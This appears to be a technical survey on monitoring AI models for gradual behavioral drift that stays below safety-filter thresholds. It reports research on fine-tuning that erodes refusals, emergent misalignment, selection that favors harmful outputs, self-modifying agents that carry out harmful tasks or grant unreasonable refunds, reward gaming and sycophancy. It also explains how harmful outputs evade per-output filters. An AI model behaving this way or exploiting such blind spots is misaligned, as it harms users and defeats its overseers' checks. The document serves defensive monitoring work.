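# Detecting gradual behavioral drift that stays below safety classifier thresholds

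## Safety filters, thresholds and the drift a pass can hide

A safety filter is a classifier that reads an AI model's input or output text, gives it a risk score, and blocks it if the score reaches a set threshold. The score is graded, usually from 0 to 1, but the verdict is only pass or block. Companies put filters around chatbots and agents (models that act through tools such as email or a file system) because even a well-trained model sometimes produces something harmful, and a filter can stop individual outputs before anyone reads them.

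Safety filters are much weaker against harm that develops gradually. A filter with a threshold of 0.5 passes a reply that scores 0.45 just as it passes one that scores 0.01, so a model can get steadily worse for weeks while the log shows only passes. Detecting this drift requires a separate tool that compares many outputs with earlier ones. Xie (2026), in *Sequential Statistical Inference for Large Language Models*, describes this as moving from the question "Is this answer good?" to "Has the system's behavior changed?"

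### From text to score to verdict

Many current filters are themselves language models, trained to answer with one word, "safe" or "unsafe". Before a language model emits a word it computes a raw number, a logit, for every word it might emit. Liu, Huang and colleagues (2024), in *On Calibration of LLM-based Guard Models for Reliable Content Moderation*, set out how to turn these into a probability. Keep the logits of the two label words, u for "unsafe" and s for "safe", ignore all the others, and normalize:

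risk score = e^u / (e^u + e^s)

Equal logits give a score of 0.5. If the "unsafe" logit is 2 lower, the score is 0.12, and if it is 5 lower, the score is 0.007. The filter then compares the score with the threshold to produce a verdict.

Other filters return several scores. OpenAI's free moderation model gives 13, one per category of harm, each with a true-or-false flag. In an example from OpenAI's developer guide, *Moderation*, a frame from a war film scores 0.86 for violence, which the model flags, and 0.38 for graphic violence, which it doesn't. The scores are more reliable for some categories than others. OpenAI's *Omni-moderation-2024-09-26 Information for developers* (2026) measures accuracy on text by the area under the precision-recall curve, where 1 is perfect, and reports results from 0.637 for threatening harassment to 0.950 for sexual content.

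An OpenAI score of 0.38 is the model's confidence that the content belongs to the category, which is different from how bad the content is. Google's *Safety and content filters* describes a filter that scores the probability and severity of harm separately for each category, so a reply can be low on one and high on the other. Most filters score only probability, so a rising average may mean that outputs are getting worse, or only that they are getting easier to classify. The risk score is a proxy metric for harm, used because nobody can observe harm directly at scale.

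A filter needs a threshold because the application must either show a reply or withhold it. Where the threshold goes is a matter of policy, so one platform may allow a reply that another blocks. *FlexGuard* (Ding, Li and colleagues, 2026) sorts content into five tiers of severity: benign, low, moderate, high and extreme. In its scheme, a strict platform allows only the benign tier, a moderate one also allows low, and a loose one allows moderate as well. The corresponding thresholds on its 0-to-100 scale are 20, 40 and 60.

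A pass or block doesn't show how far a score was from the threshold, so it loses most of the information about degree. *Beyond the Flag* (Krishnan, Ahn and Kim, 2026) measured this loss by comparing commercial moderation tools with one psychiatrist, who rated 516 posts from an online suicide forum on a four-level scale. The best tool had an F1 of 0.860 at separating lower from higher risk (F1 combines how many cases a tool catches with how many of its catches are right; 1 is perfect). Its F1 across the four levels was 0.395, because it kept assigning the most severe level. A general language model prompted with a clinician's definitions of the levels reached 0.562. Some of the information about degree can therefore be recovered, but not from the flag, and not entirely from the underlying score.

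### What sub-threshold drift is

Sub-threshold drift is a sustained movement of behavior toward harm while individual outputs or steps still pass the filter. A single strange answer does not count, because any model will occasionally produce one. Nor do changes of style, length or topic, which can move the filter's score without making anyone worse off. Drift is a change in behavior, so the score can stay flat while it happens or rise without it. Fine-tuning (further training on new data) and automated search over a model's own prompts or code can both cause drift.

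A made-up example shows how drift can go unnoticed when outputs keep passing the filter. Suppose the risk scores of a model's outputs follow a normal distribution with a standard deviation of 0.08, and the filter blocks scores above 0.5. If the mean score is 0.10, the threshold is five standard deviations above it, and the operator should expect about 0.003 blocks in 10,000 outputs. If the mean doubles to 0.20, the threshold is still 3.75 standard deviations away, and the expected number of blocks rises to only about 0.9, with roughly a 41% chance of no blocks at all. An operator who watches only the block count would probably see at most one block in those 10,000 outputs, even though the mean risk score has doubled.

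Comparing the scores of 20 outputs from before the change with those of 20 from after is enough to detect it, which 10,000 verdicts could not do. The two averages differ by 0.10, and the standard error of that difference is 0.08 × √(2/20), or about 0.025. The difference is therefore about four standard errors, far more than chance would plausibly produce.

### Real scores bunch at the ends

That example makes the method look better than it would on real risk scores, which rarely form a bell curve. Real scores cluster near 0 and 1 because, under the formula above, a gap of five between the two logits is enough to put the score within 0.01 of 0 or 1.

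In published measurements, safety filters' scores often cluster near the extremes. Liu and colleagues tested nine filters in 2024 and found that for several of them, including Llama Guard and WildGuard, most predictions had a confidence between 90% and 100%. *When Are Reasoning-Based Guardrails Not Efficient?* (Na, 2026) examined a newer kind of filter that writes out its reasoning before its verdict, and found that 99.8% of its scores were at 0 or 1. *Online Shift Detection and Conformal Adaptation for Deployed Safety Classifiers* (Leong, 2026) recorded the scores that four filters gave to harmless prompts. For one of them, a small DeBERTa model that Leong had trained as a safety classifier, the standard deviation was 0.087. That is close to the 0.08 in the example, but the scores cluster near zero.

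In the extreme case where every score is exactly 0 or 1, the average score equals the block rate, so the graded score has no advantage. A rise in the mean from 0.10 to 0.20 would then be a doubling of the block rate from 10% to 20%, which an operator would notice over 10,000 outputs without a statistical test. The two samples of 20 would differ by about 0.9 standard errors instead of four. Real filters lie between the two extremes, and the closer a filter is to this one, the less a monitor gains from its scores.

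An operator with access to the logits can recover some of the differences that the 0-to-1 scale compresses. If the harmful label trails by 8 logits on one output and by 5 on another, the scores are 0.0003 and 0.007, which are nearly the same even though the logits differ by 3. That difference may or may not track harm. Rescaling also can't correct a score that is confidently wrong. *Safety Reconstructed* (2026) measured how often filters misclassify an example with more than 90% confidence, and found that Qwen3Guard had a comparatively high rate of such errors, despite being among the strongest at ranking harmful content above harmless. A harmful output that scores 0.02 will pass the filter and barely change the average score.

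### Four patterns that look alike in a log of passes

**Every output becomes slightly worse.** *Medical Fine-Tuning Reshapes, Not Reduces, Patient-Facing AI Risk* (2026) grades the severity of a reply from 0 to 5, using fixed examples as anchors. Advice to try a saline rinse from the pharmacy is a 1, and "stop your insulin" is a 5. Suppose a medical assistant's typical answer slides over some months from 1 to 2 and then toward 3, with firmer treatment advice and fewer suggestions to see a doctor. A filter set to stop 5s would pass all of these answers. If the patients' questions have stayed the same, the model has drifted, as in the 0.10-to-0.20 example. A better threshold would help only partly, because the whole distribution of outputs has shifted and any threshold in the middle of it would separate replies that barely differ.

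**A small but growing share becomes bad.** A coding assistant leaves a password written into the program in one answer out of 100, and later in one out of 25, while its other answers stay as good as ever. This is also model drift, but it has little effect on the average score. Suppose the ordinary answers score 0.10 on average, with the same spread as before, and the bad ones 0.40. When bad answers make up 4% of the stream (its contamination share), the overall mean rises only from 0.10 to 0.112. Detecting that rise with 80% probability, using a test with a 5% false alarm rate, takes nearly 900 outputs in each sample, compared with ten for the shift from 0.10 to 0.20.

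A better threshold might be the fix here, since a cut at 0.3 would catch most of the bad answers one by one. Whether a threshold works depends on where the harmful text scores. Leong tested harmful prompts to which an attack program had added character strings chosen to make DeBERTa rate the prompts safe. Where the strings reached the filter intact, the prompts scored near 0.01, and a monitor of those scores missed the change in 38 of 40 runs. The test had only 22 such prompts, too few for any monitor to do well. Even a monitor attached to a different filter, which gave the same prompts an average score of 0.78, caught the change in only 14 of 40 runs. Still, no threshold on DeBERTa's score can separate harmful prompts that score 0.01 from harmless ones with the same score.

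**Harmless steps can add up to a harmful whole.** *SafetyDrift* (Dhodapkar and Pishori, 2026) gives the standard example, in which an agent reads a confidential file, summarizes it, and emails the summary to someone outside the company. Reading a file and sending an email are each fine alone, but here they combine to leak confidential information. The paper formally defines such a case as a run that violates a safety property even though every action in it is safe given its immediate context.

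A single run can move toward harm in this way even on the model's first day in service, without any change in the model. No threshold on single steps will fix this, because every step scores low. If an operator made the filter strict enough to block reading files, the agent couldn't do its job.

**The users' requests change while the model does not.** A model used as a chemistry tutor might serve an introductory class in the autumn and an advanced one in the spring. *Constitutional Classifiers* (2025), a paper on filters built to resist jailbreaks (prompts that get a model past its safety rules), reports wrongful blocks on 1.5% of the questions in an easier chemistry test and 26% in a harder one, though larger versions of the filter generally did better. With that filter, the tutor's rate of wrongful blocks could rise more than fifteenfold even though the model and threshold stayed the same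 and nobody was harmed. Leong found a similar problem with fiction, where DeBERTa rated 62% of the harmless creative-writing prompts unsafe.

The model hasn't drifted in this case, and moving the threshold would only fit the filter to this term's students. The sensible response is to find out what changed. Sending the model the same requests every week keeps changes in the users from affecting the comparison, but it misses any misbehavior that only new kinds of requests would trigger.

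Changes can also originate in the retrieval system, the tools, the feedback loop with users and the policy on refusals, according to Xie. The filter itself may change, too. OpenAI plans to keep upgrading its moderation model and warns that rules built on its scores may need recalibration. Google doesn't change the filter for a model it has already released but may change it for the next one, so a customer who upgrades can get a new model and a new filter at the same time. Rescoring stored outputs from before the change with the new filter shows how much of the shift in scores is due to the filter.

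### How to describe an alarm

Every monitor compares present behavior with a reference, a sample of earlier behavior taken as acceptable. In Leong's main experiments, the reference is the first 100 or 200 scores of a stream and stays frozen from then on. Freezing matters for slow drift because a reference that keeps updating will come to include the drift it is meant to detect. But harmless traffic also shifts over the months, so Leong recommends a rolling reference for long deployments. Both approaches are reasonable but they conflict, so an operator who uses a rolling reference should probably keep an old frozen sample as well.

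The monitor computes a statistic from the reference and the latest scores. It raises an alarm the first time the statistic passes a limit, which the operator sets according to how many false alarms they can tolerate. The false-alarm rate is the probability that a monitor raises an alarm within a stated period or stream when nothing relevant has changed. People often leave out the period. If a daily check has a 1% chance of a false alarm and the checks are independent, the chance of at least one false alarm over 100 days is 63%. Some methods therefore use the average run length instead, which is the mean number of observations before an alarm.

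The false-alarm rate also holds only for traffic similar to the sample used to set the limit. Leong's score monitor for DeBERTa had a false-alarm rate of 4.3% on uniform harmless prompts and 23.4% on a harmless mixture that included code, fiction and longer conversations. Resetting the limit on a representative sample of the mixture lowered the mixture's rate to 2.6%.

Detection delay is the number of outputs, batches or steps between the start of drift and the alarm. In Leong's experiments, the delay averaged about 40 prompts with a window of the latest 100 scores. Those experiments tested abrupt changes from harmless prompts to mostly harmful ones, so the figure understates the delay to expect with gradual drift. Raising the alarm limit reduces false alarms but increases the delay.

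The minimum detectable drift is the smallest change that a measurement would detect with a stated probability, usually 80%. In the bell-curve example, with a 5% chance of a false alarm, two samples of 20 scores can detect a shift in the mean of about 0.07, and two samples of 500 can detect about 0.014. When Leong simulated a steady trickle of harmful prompts into a harmless stream, the same kind of 100-score monitor reached 80% detection only once the harmful share was 20%. At 10%, it would usually have raised no alarm. The absence of an alarm is evidence only against drift at or above the monitor's minimum detectable drift, so an operator needs to know that number to interpret the result.

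### Why not just lower the threshold?

If outputs are drifting up toward the blocking threshold of 0.5, lowering it to 0.3 helps only a little. In the bell-curve example, the lower threshold blocks about 62 in 10,000 acceptable outputs before the drift, where the old one blocked practically none. After the drift, it blocks about 1,060 in 10,000, so nearly nine in ten of the worse outputs still pass. A threshold of 0.2 stops half of the worse outputs, but it also blocks about 1,060 in every 10,000 acceptable outputs, even when nothing has drifted.

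Real filters can raise more false alarms than that. Na's own filter, ResponseGuard, rescores an answer after each sentence and stops it as soon as the score reaches the threshold. At a threshold of 0.5, it cut off 95% of harmful answers before they finished but also interrupted 28.5% of harmless ones, which leaves little room to lower the threshold. Moving the threshold in either direction would have little effect on the reasoning filter, whose scores sat at 0 or 1. When Na required that filter to flag no more than 1% of harmless content, it caught only about a tenth as much harmful content as before.

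Changing a filter's threshold doesn't make its confidence scores measure severity. Ding and colleagues retuned the thresholds of several binary filters for each of the strict, moderate and loose policies. Qwen3Guard's F1 on users' prompts still fell from 83 under the strict policy to 67 under the loose one. Its scores separated harmless prompts from questionable ones much better than questionable from severe, and a new threshold can't fix that because it doesn't change how the scores rank the prompts.

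Drift can go undetected below any threshold. Lowering the threshold from 0.5 to 0.3 leaves less room for it, but scores can still rise from 0.1 to just under 0.3 without being flagged, because the filter checks each output separately and keeps no record of earlier scores.

An operator can get most of the benefit of the lower threshold without blocking more outputs by keeping the threshold at 0.5 and counting the outputs that score above 0.3. In the example, that count rises from 62 to about 1,060 per 10,000, an obvious increase, and the counting doesn't block any acceptable answers. This is a crude form of monitoring, and it works only if the filter produces scores between 0.3 and 0.5.

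## Drift from fine-tuning, search and self-modifying agents

A model's behavior drifts only when something changes the model, the material it works from, or how a system chooses among its outputs. Most of the published evidence concerns fine-tuning, search, and agents that rewrite their own memory, tools or instructions. Each of these can change behavior substantially without anyone intending harm, while a safety filter keeps passing the outputs. They differ in how quickly they change behavior, which matters because a monitor that looks for trends needs the change to be gradual enough to track.

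### Ordinary training data can weaken refusals

Businesses fine-tune chat models on their own material, which can weaken the models' safety training even when the material is harmless (Qi and colleagues, 2023). To see how common this is, Cao, Lyu and colleagues made 138 fine-tuned versions of eight chat models for *Harmfulness Remains Linearly Decodable While Refusal Behavior Degrades under Benign Fine-Tuning* (2026). They used five ordinary datasets: three of general instructions or coding requests with answers, one of school mathematics problems (GSM8K), and one of medical exam questions. Most runs used LoRA, a low-compute method that trains a small add-on and leaves the original weights unchanged, and every run lasted only 200 steps. The researchers then sent every model 288 harmful requests and had another model label the answers.

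In 84 of the 138 versions, the share of harmful requests that the model complied with rose by at least 10 percentage points. Llama-3.1-8B's compliance rate rose from 0.7% to between 34% and 59% after LoRA training on the instruction and coding data, and to between 54% and 84% after training that changed all its weights. Training on the mathematics and medical questions mostly did little damage, although GSM8K raised compliance by 23 to 35 points in one model, OLMo-2-13B. Repeating a run with a different random seed could change the result by up to 26 points.

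*RefusalGuard* (2026) reports that fine-tuning Llama-3.1-8B on GSM8K made it substantially less safe, but Cao and colleagues found practically no loss of safety. Different training settings or safety tests could explain the conflict. Either way, an operator can't tell from the training data whether a model will keep refusing harmful requests, and has to test each new version.

The filter's log may show very little of this. If one request in 1,000 is harmful and compliance rises from 0.7% to 50%, harmful answers rise from 0.07 to 5 in every 10,000 outputs. The filter should block the blatant ones, such as a plan for robbing a bank, but others look innocuous. When asked for tools that scrape email addresses, Llama trained on the Alpaca instruction dataset gave a numbered list of program names, which contains little for a filter to flag. Sending the same few hundred harmful requests to the model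 before and after fine-tuning would reveal the change immediately.

### Narrow training can spoil unrelated answers

That test would miss a different effect of fine-tuning. Emergent misalignment is broad harmful behavior that appears after fine-tuning on a narrow set of harmful examples. Betley and colleagues discovered it in 2025 when they trained models to write insecure code and then asked them about unrelated topics. Some answers said that AI should enslave humanity. *Emergent Misalignment Recruits a Pre-existing Persona Subspace* (2026) reports that, in the original experiment, 20% of answers were misaligned on eight questions Betley's team had selected, and 6% on 48 questions they had fixed in advance. The 6% figure better indicates how common the behavior was. When Betley's team presented the same code as material for a security course, most of the broad misalignment disappeared, so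 insecure code alone can't be the cause.

Later experiments produced both much larger and much smaller effects. In *Activation Steering for Aligned Open-ended Generation without Sacrificing Coherence* (2026), training Llama-3.3-70B on risky financial advice raised its rate of misaligned answers from 0 to about 41%. *A Calibrated Instrument for Detecting Disposition Drift in Language Models* (Kaplan, 2026) cites work by Dickson in which nine open models trained on insecure code gave misaligned answers 0.68% of the time, compared with 0.07% without that training.

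Fine-tuning on data that looks harmless can also cause broad misalignment. In *What Shapes Emergent Misalignment?*, Zhang, Weckauff and colleagues (2026) trained models on people's answers to chemistry questions from a public forum. The most downvoted answers caused more misalignment, but the most upvoted ones caused some too.

*Not All Misalignment Is Alike* (2026) treats emergent misalignment and the loss of refusals as distinct failures. A model that has lost its refusals helps with harmful requests, while an emergently misaligned model may give harmful answers to harmless ones. In *An Emergent Mirage*, Rao, Gong and colleagues (2026) trained Qwen2.5-14B on risky financial advice. The model began giving misaligned answers to eight innocent questions but showed no strong sign of misalignment on StrongREJECT, a standard set of harmful requests. An operator therefore needs fixed sets of both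 ordinary questions and harmful requests, and a judge that grades the content of the answers.

A safety filter is poorly suited to that grading. Advice to put one's savings into a single speculative investment contains no violence, harassment or instructions for a crime, so it can score near zero unless the filter has a category for bad advice.

Researchers still dispute why narrow fine-tuning has such broad effects. *Emergent Misalignment Recruits a Pre-existing Persona Subspace* argues that fine-tuning draws on something like a bad character, already present in the model as a few directions in its internal activations. Four unrelated kinds of harmful training data shared these directions. Removing them throughout fine-tuning cut broad misalignment from 27.7% to zero, and adding them to a model with no harmful training produced up to 45.4% misalignment. The effect grew with the amount added,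 which suggests that the underlying change is a matter of degree even if the model's answers sometimes appear to change abruptly.

### Hosted models change under the same name

People who use a model through a company's service see one version replace another, often under the same name, but don't see the training. Chen, Zaharia and Zou (2023), in *How Is ChatGPT's Behavior Changing over Time?*, compared the March and June 2023 versions of GPT-4 and found that its accuracy at telling prime numbers from composite ones had fallen from 84% to 51%.

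OpenAI's *Sycophancy in GPT-4o* explains that the company withdrew an April 2025 update to the model because the new version flattered users too much. Flattery can do harm when it encourages someone's delusions, but none of the 13 categories in OpenAI's moderation model covers it. A model could therefore become far more flattering without changing its score in any category.

Kirgis, Hawriluk and colleagues (2026), in *LLM Spirals of Delusion*, measured this kind of behavior directly. In October 2025 they ran 14 conversations of 20 turns each between ChatGPT-5 and a language model playing a user with delusional or conspiratorial ideas. They accessed ChatGPT-5 through OpenAI's programming interface (API), under the name gpt-5-chat-latest. They compared the results with August results from an existing benchmark, SpiralBench, which had used the same 14 opening prompts and the same model name.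 In August the model had shown about ten times as much negative behavior, such as flattery and reinforcing delusions, as positive behavior, such as pushing back. In October positive behavior was more frequent than negative by a similar factor.

GPT-4o scored about the same on both dates, so a difference in testing procedure is less likely to explain the change in ChatGPT-5. That change was an improvement, so it isn't sub-threshold drift, but a change for the worse could happen the same way. Two dates are too few to tell whether the behavior changed in one release or several.

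In the same study, GPT-4o displayed nearly twice as much negative behavior through the API as on the ChatGPT website. An auditor who tests only the API could therefore miss a change in behavior on the website, or report one that website users never experience.

### Selection among outputs that all pass

Search can make outputs riskier without changing the weights. The simplest version is best-of-N selection, in which a system generates N candidates, discards any that the filter blocks, and keeps the remaining candidate that scores highest on some objective, such as predicted user satisfaction. If riskier candidates tend to score higher, selection favors them.

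Suppose the candidates that pass have risk scores spread evenly between 0 and 0.5, and the objective always rises with risk. The winner is then the riskiest of the N. Its score falls below some value x only if all N candidates fall below x, which has probability (x/0.5)^N. The average of that distribution is

expected risk score = 0.5 × N/(N + 1)

The expected score is 0.25 with one candidate, 0.45 with nine, and 0.495 with 99. Every output passes in all three cases. An operator who raised N from one to nine over several months would nearly double the average risk score without any additional blocks, and might well see user satisfaction improve.

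Real objectives track risk less closely, which softens the effect. Let the objective match the risk ranking with probability r for each candidate, and otherwise be random. The correlation between the two is then r, and the expected score of the winner becomes

0.25 + r × (0.5N/(N + 1) − 0.25)

If the objective has a correlation of 0.3 with risk, selecting the best of nine candidates raises the average risk from 0.25 to 0.31, and selecting the best of 99 raises it to about 0.32. Adding more candidates cannot raise it above 0.325. Selection leaves the average at 0.25 if the objective is unrelated to risk, and lowers it if safer answers score better on the objective.

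The even spread is also unrealistic because real risk scores bunch near zero. It may be more realistic to suppose that 5% of the passing candidates are harmful but get low risk scores from the filter, and that the objective prefers them whenever one is available. With N passing candidates, the chance of selecting a harmful one is then 1 − 0.95^N, which is 5% for one candidate, 37% for nine and over 99% for 99. The risk scores may not change at all, so the operator would need some other measure of harm to notice the increase.

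Shao, Ren and colleagues (2025), in *Your Agent May Misevolve*, measured a case of this. They used AFlow, a program that searches for better workflows (the steps an AI system follows to complete a task). It ran for 20 rounds and optimized only for success on coding problems. The winning workflow generated three solutions independently, then chose among them. On requests for harmful code, the system's refusal rate fell from 36.3% to 5.6%, and the rate at which it produced the code rose from 54.4% to 83.1%. The researchers traced the change to the selection step, which tended to choose more detailed solutions, and more detailed malicious programs tend to be the ones that work.

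This is one search on one model, run without a safety filter. It is good evidence that selecting for quality can also select for harm, but it doesn't show how much of that harm a filter would have let through.

Reinforcement learning can build a similar preference into the weights, because it strengthens whatever behavior earned reward. Kaplan cites a 2025 result by MacDiarmid and colleagues in which a model learned to game its reward on coding tasks and then misbehaved in ways unrelated to code.

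### Agents that change themselves

Some agents keep learning after deployment, for example by retraining their model, saving notes on past tasks, writing new tools or revising their own instructions. Shao and colleagues coined the word "misevolution" for cases where this makes an agent worse in ways nobody intended. They tested several routes to it, including the workflow search.

In another experiment, a model trained itself for 200 steps using Absolute-Zero, a method in which a model invents coding problems and trains on its own attempts to solve them. Every 10 steps, the researchers tested it on HarmBench, a collection of harmful requests. Its rate of safe answers trended downward throughout, even though the training data contained nothing explicitly harmful.

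Memory alone could do similar damage. A coding agent built on Qwen3-Coder-480B saved the strategies it learned over three rounds of ordinary software problems. With those strategies in memory, it refused 54.4% of requests for harmful code, down from 99.4%, and successfully carried out 20.6%, up from 0.6%.

To test tool reuse, the researchers gave agents pairs of similar tasks. For example, an agent might write a tool to unpack an ordinary archive file, then reuse it on an archive that someone had rigged to overwrite system files. Across eight models, agents behaved unsafely on the second task in 65.5% of cases on average. That is a serious hazard, but the experiment had no comparison agent without the tool, so it doesn't measure how much the tool increased unsafe behavior.

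Zhao, Zhang and colleagues (2026) studied memory more closely in *On Safety Risks in Experience-Driven Self-Evolving Agents*. Their agents completed only harmless tasks, on simulated websites or in a simulated household, and saved short notes on what had worked. The weights of the seven underlying models never changed, but all seven then carried out more harmful tasks than before. In one version of the experiment, the share of 100 harmful web-browsing tasks that GPT-4o carried out rose from 37% to 50%, and Claude 4.5 Sonnet's share rose from 17% to 23%.

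Length alone can degrade a model's performance, so the researchers also replaced the notes with extra instructions of the same length. GPT-4o's rate was 51% with the notes and 38% with the extra instructions, close to the original 37%. The increase therefore came from the content of the notes, which described how to get things done but rarely when to stop.

Part of the increase came from agents that had been safe only because they couldn't complete the task. The researchers read cases where notes had turned a safe response into an unsafe one. In up to 39% of them, depending on the model and test, the notes had mainly fixed formatting errors that used to stop the agent from finishing. Adding examples of refusals to the memory limited the harm but made the agents refuse more harmless requests.

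Agents behave differently from one run to the next, so any particular failure can be due to chance even when the notes raise the average. Das, Viswanathan and colleagues (2026), in *SEABENCH*, tried to separate the two causes by running agents in pairs, one that could modify itself and one that couldn't. The agents worked as personal assistants with access to a fictional user's email, calendar, finances and health records. Each of the 48 task sequences had five tasks during which an agent could update its instructions, memory or tools, followed by five safety tests with updating switched off.

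In the headline result, the self-modifying agents failed 316 of 720 safety tests and their partners failed none. The partners had no failures because an automated search rewrote the tests up to five times, looking for cases where the self-modifying agent failed and its partner stayed safe. The count over every version of every task is more informative. On that count, the self-modifying agents failed 1,105 of 3,435 attempts (32%) and their partners failed 833 of 3,435 (24%).

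Chance is unlikely to explain the eight-point gap, since only the self-modifying agent failed in 514 cases and only its partner failed in 242. But the partners failed three quarters as often overall, so most of the failures would probably have happened without self-modification. The search also targeted weaknesses in the self-modifying agents, so the gap may overstate the effect in ordinary use.

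The updates often looked like improvements. On the 720 safety tests, self-modifying agents completed 47% of the tasks and their partners completed 36%. One agent wrote a tool that hid sensitive information only when an option was switched on, though hiding it should have been the default. Later steps that called the tool could look normal. Das and colleagues built a monitor to read one model's written reasoning. It caught 56 of 79 harmful outputs and wrongly flagged 11 of 113 safe ones. It caught about 90% of the failures caused by changed instructions or memory, but only 55% of those caused by tools, where the fault lay in stored code.

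### How gradual is the movement?

Fine-tuning changes behavior fastest at the start. In the runs by Cao and colleagues that ended with weaker refusals, compliance with harmful requests rose by 9 points in the first 25 steps (about 0.36 points per step) and by another 13 over the remaining 175 (about 0.07 per step).

Emergent misalignment follows no single pattern. Comparing fine-tunes of several models, Zhang and colleagues found that misalignment usually grew smoothly, on a logarithmic curve, as the model fitted the harmful data better. But models can fit such data within a few steps, so misalignment that grows smoothly with fit can still appear suddenly during training. Rao and colleagues tested their model every 25 steps and saw misalignment spike as soon as training on risky advice began. They also found a sharp turning point in the weights around step 200 the first time they trained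 on risky advice, but not in later phases of training, and such turning points didn't reliably coincide with changes in behavior.

Some apparent jumps come from the way misalignment is measured. Rao and colleagues counted an answer as misaligned if a judge scored its alignment below 30 out of 100. If a model's typical score fell from 90 to 35, that count would barely change, but a further fall to 25 would look like a large, sudden change. The cutoff hides gradual drift just as a safety filter's threshold does. Reasoning can also hide drift. Kaplan trained a reasoning model on mixtures of good and harmful advice, and its answers hardly changed until 90% of the advice was harmful, although measurements of its internal activations changed steadily throughout.

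Frequent measurement helps when drift builds gradually. Nghiem, Ho and colleagues (2026), in *Trait-space Monitoring for Emergent Misalignment During Supervised Finetuning*, checked models every 10 training steps. In 20 of 24 harmful runs using LoRA, their monitor of internal activations raised an alarm by the time misaligned answers became common enough to count as dangerous. When the researchers trained all the weights, the internal drift had reached its full size by step 10, so there was almost no gradual change left to track.

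A slow change during training reaches users as a jump if the company releases only the finished model. The operator of a customer-service bot may see 0.7% compliance one day and 50% the next. Only someone with access to the intermediate copies of the model could have seen compliance rise gradually.

Drift in self-modifying agents ranges from steady decline to sudden failure. The self-training runs of Shao and colleagues come closest to the slow decline that trend monitoring relies on. Their customer-service agent, by contrast, remained stable for 50 rounds, then granted one unreasonable refund and received a high rating for it. By round 60, it had adopted the rule that refunds please customers. The researchers used only 10 test questions at each check, so they could have missed a small earlier decline, but a trend monitor would probably have given no warning.

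In the agents that Zhao and colleagues studied, the rate of harm rose quickly, then leveled off and did not fall again. *SAHOO* (Sahoo, Chadha and colleagues, 2026) reports a similar curve for a model that repeatedly revises its own answers. The paper's drift index rose early and leveled off within three to five cycles.

Zhao and colleagues also ran one agent for more than 800 steps and describe a continuing decline in safety. Its rate of unsafe behavior rose from about 52% to just over 55%. This is weak evidence for slow drift, because the test had only 657 cases. If the two measurements were independent, the standard error of their difference would be about 2.8 points, nearly as large as the rise. Detecting a real 3-point rise from 52% with 80% probability would take about 4,300 cases in each measurement.

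In these experiments, drift most often rises quickly at first and then levels off. This leaves little time for a monitor that extrapolates a trend, but one that compares current behavior with a frozen reference can still detect the change, because the behavior stays changed. The comparison gives no advance warning, so the harm done before the alarm depends on how soon the next check comes. It makes sense to check on a fixed schedule and also whenever something changes the system, such as a new model version or a batch of new memories.

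## Graded scores of model outputs

Each scheduled check needs a numerical proxy for harm and an estimate of how much that number varies when nothing has changed. An operator can get both by asking the old and new models the same fixed set of questions, scoring every answer, and averaging the differences. This works for any model the operator can query, even without access to its weights.

### A difference with an error bar

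Suppose the old model's answer to question i scores a_i and the new model's scores b_i. The difference is d_i = b_i − a_i, and the average of these differences over n questions is the estimate of drift. Miller (2024), in *Adding Error Bars to Evals*, gives its standard error:

standard error = (standard deviation of the d_i) / √n

The 95% interval extends 1.96 standard errors on either side of the estimate. The minimum detectable drift is 2.8 standard errors, the sum of 1.96 for a test with a 5% false-alarm rate and 0.84 for an 80% chance of detection.

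Suppose a judge rates the old and new models' answers to the same 60 questions from 1 (harmful) to 7 (harmless). The new model averages 0.4 points lower, and the per-question differences have a standard deviation of 1. The standard error is then 0.13 and the 95% confidence interval runs from −0.65 to −0.15, so the answers have almost certainly become worse. The smallest drift this test would detect 80% of the time is 0.36 points.

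Using the same questions for both models makes the comparison much more precise, because some questions are harder for both models and subtracting question by question removes that shared difficulty. If each model's ratings have a standard deviation of 1.5, giving each model a different 60 questions would raise the standard error to 0.27. The interval would then run from −0.94 to +0.14, and the operator couldn't tell whether anything had changed.

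Collecting several answers to each question also helps, because a model answers differently each time. With K answers per question, the variance of a model's average score is

(variance between questions + variance within a question / K) / n

Sampling more answers per question shrinks only the second term. In Miller's example, scores are 0 or 1 and questions range evenly from impossible to easy. Two answers per question cut the variance by a third and four cut it by half, but the reduction can never exceed two thirds. Lowering the model's temperature, the setting that controls its randomness, is a poor substitute because it changes the model's behavior.

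Wang (2025), in *Measuring all the noises of LLM Evals*, reports the effect of pairing and averaging on HumanEval, a coding test with 164 problems. Without either, two models that solve about half the problems must differ by 11 percentage points before the gap is statistically significant. Either one alone lowers that to 8 points, and both together lower it to between 2 and 4. *evalci* (2026) describes a Python library that does these calculations.

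### What to score

A safety filter's raw risk score requires no extra computation, since the filter already produces it, but the score may barely change in response to mild harm. In *How Much Do LLM-as-a-Judge Design Choices Matter?*, Vaugrante and Hagendorff (2026) collected toxicity ratings from 15 people for each of 521 sentences, on a scale from 1 to 7. Two popular toxicity classifiers, Detoxify and Perspective, scored 1.03 and 0.82 points too low on average, while language models acting as judges were off by 0.16.

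Part of that gap may come from converting the classifiers' probabilities to a severity scale. A constant error would cancel out in a before-and-after comparison, but if a classifier's scores bunch near zero, they would barely rise when mild toxicity increases.

A judge is a language model that rates answers against written instructions. Vaugrante and Hagendorff tried 10 judge models with four rating scales and three lengths of instructions. Most combinations came close to the human average, but changing only the scale shifted a judge's average error by up to 0.93 points. Scales from 0 to 1 and 0 to 100 were slightly more accurate than seven-point ones, whereas *Grading Scale Impact on LLM-as-a-Judge* (2026) found the best agreement with people on a 0-to-5 scale. For measuring drift, which scale is used matters less than keeping the scale, instructions and judge model the same throughout.

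The third option is to measure the share of answers to a battery (a set of questions about one kind of behavior) that get an acceptable label. This rate is easy to interpret, but it misses any change in the answers that doesn't change their labels.

### Kaplan's experiment with known amounts of harmful data

Kaplan tested how well such a battery detects drift of known strength. The training data was 6,000 medical questions, each with a correct answer and a subtly harmful one. Kaplan fine-tuned Qwen3.5-9B, which can reason before it answers, on mixtures with 0 to 100% harmful answers. For Llama 3.1 8B, which has no reasoning phase, the mixtures had 0, 75, 90 and 100% harmful answers. The questions and the amount of training stayed the same, so only the share of harmful answers differed.

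The self-interest battery tests whether a model turns down resources, access or influence that its task doesn't require. The oversight battery tests whether it accepts being stopped or modified. Each has 30 questions, phrased six ways, for a total of 180 prompts. A third battery consists of 35 harmful requests from HarmBench. Another language model, Llama-3.3-70B, sorted the answers into categories, only one of which counted as aligned, so hedging lowered a model's score as much as taking the resources did.

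Before looking for drift, Kaplan ran a null test in which every model answered every question twice. The true difference between two sets of answers from the same model is zero, so any measured difference is noise. On self-interest, the two sets typically differed by about 3 percentage points. Across 40 combinations of model and settings, the 95% interval for the difference excluded zero twice, as expected by chance.

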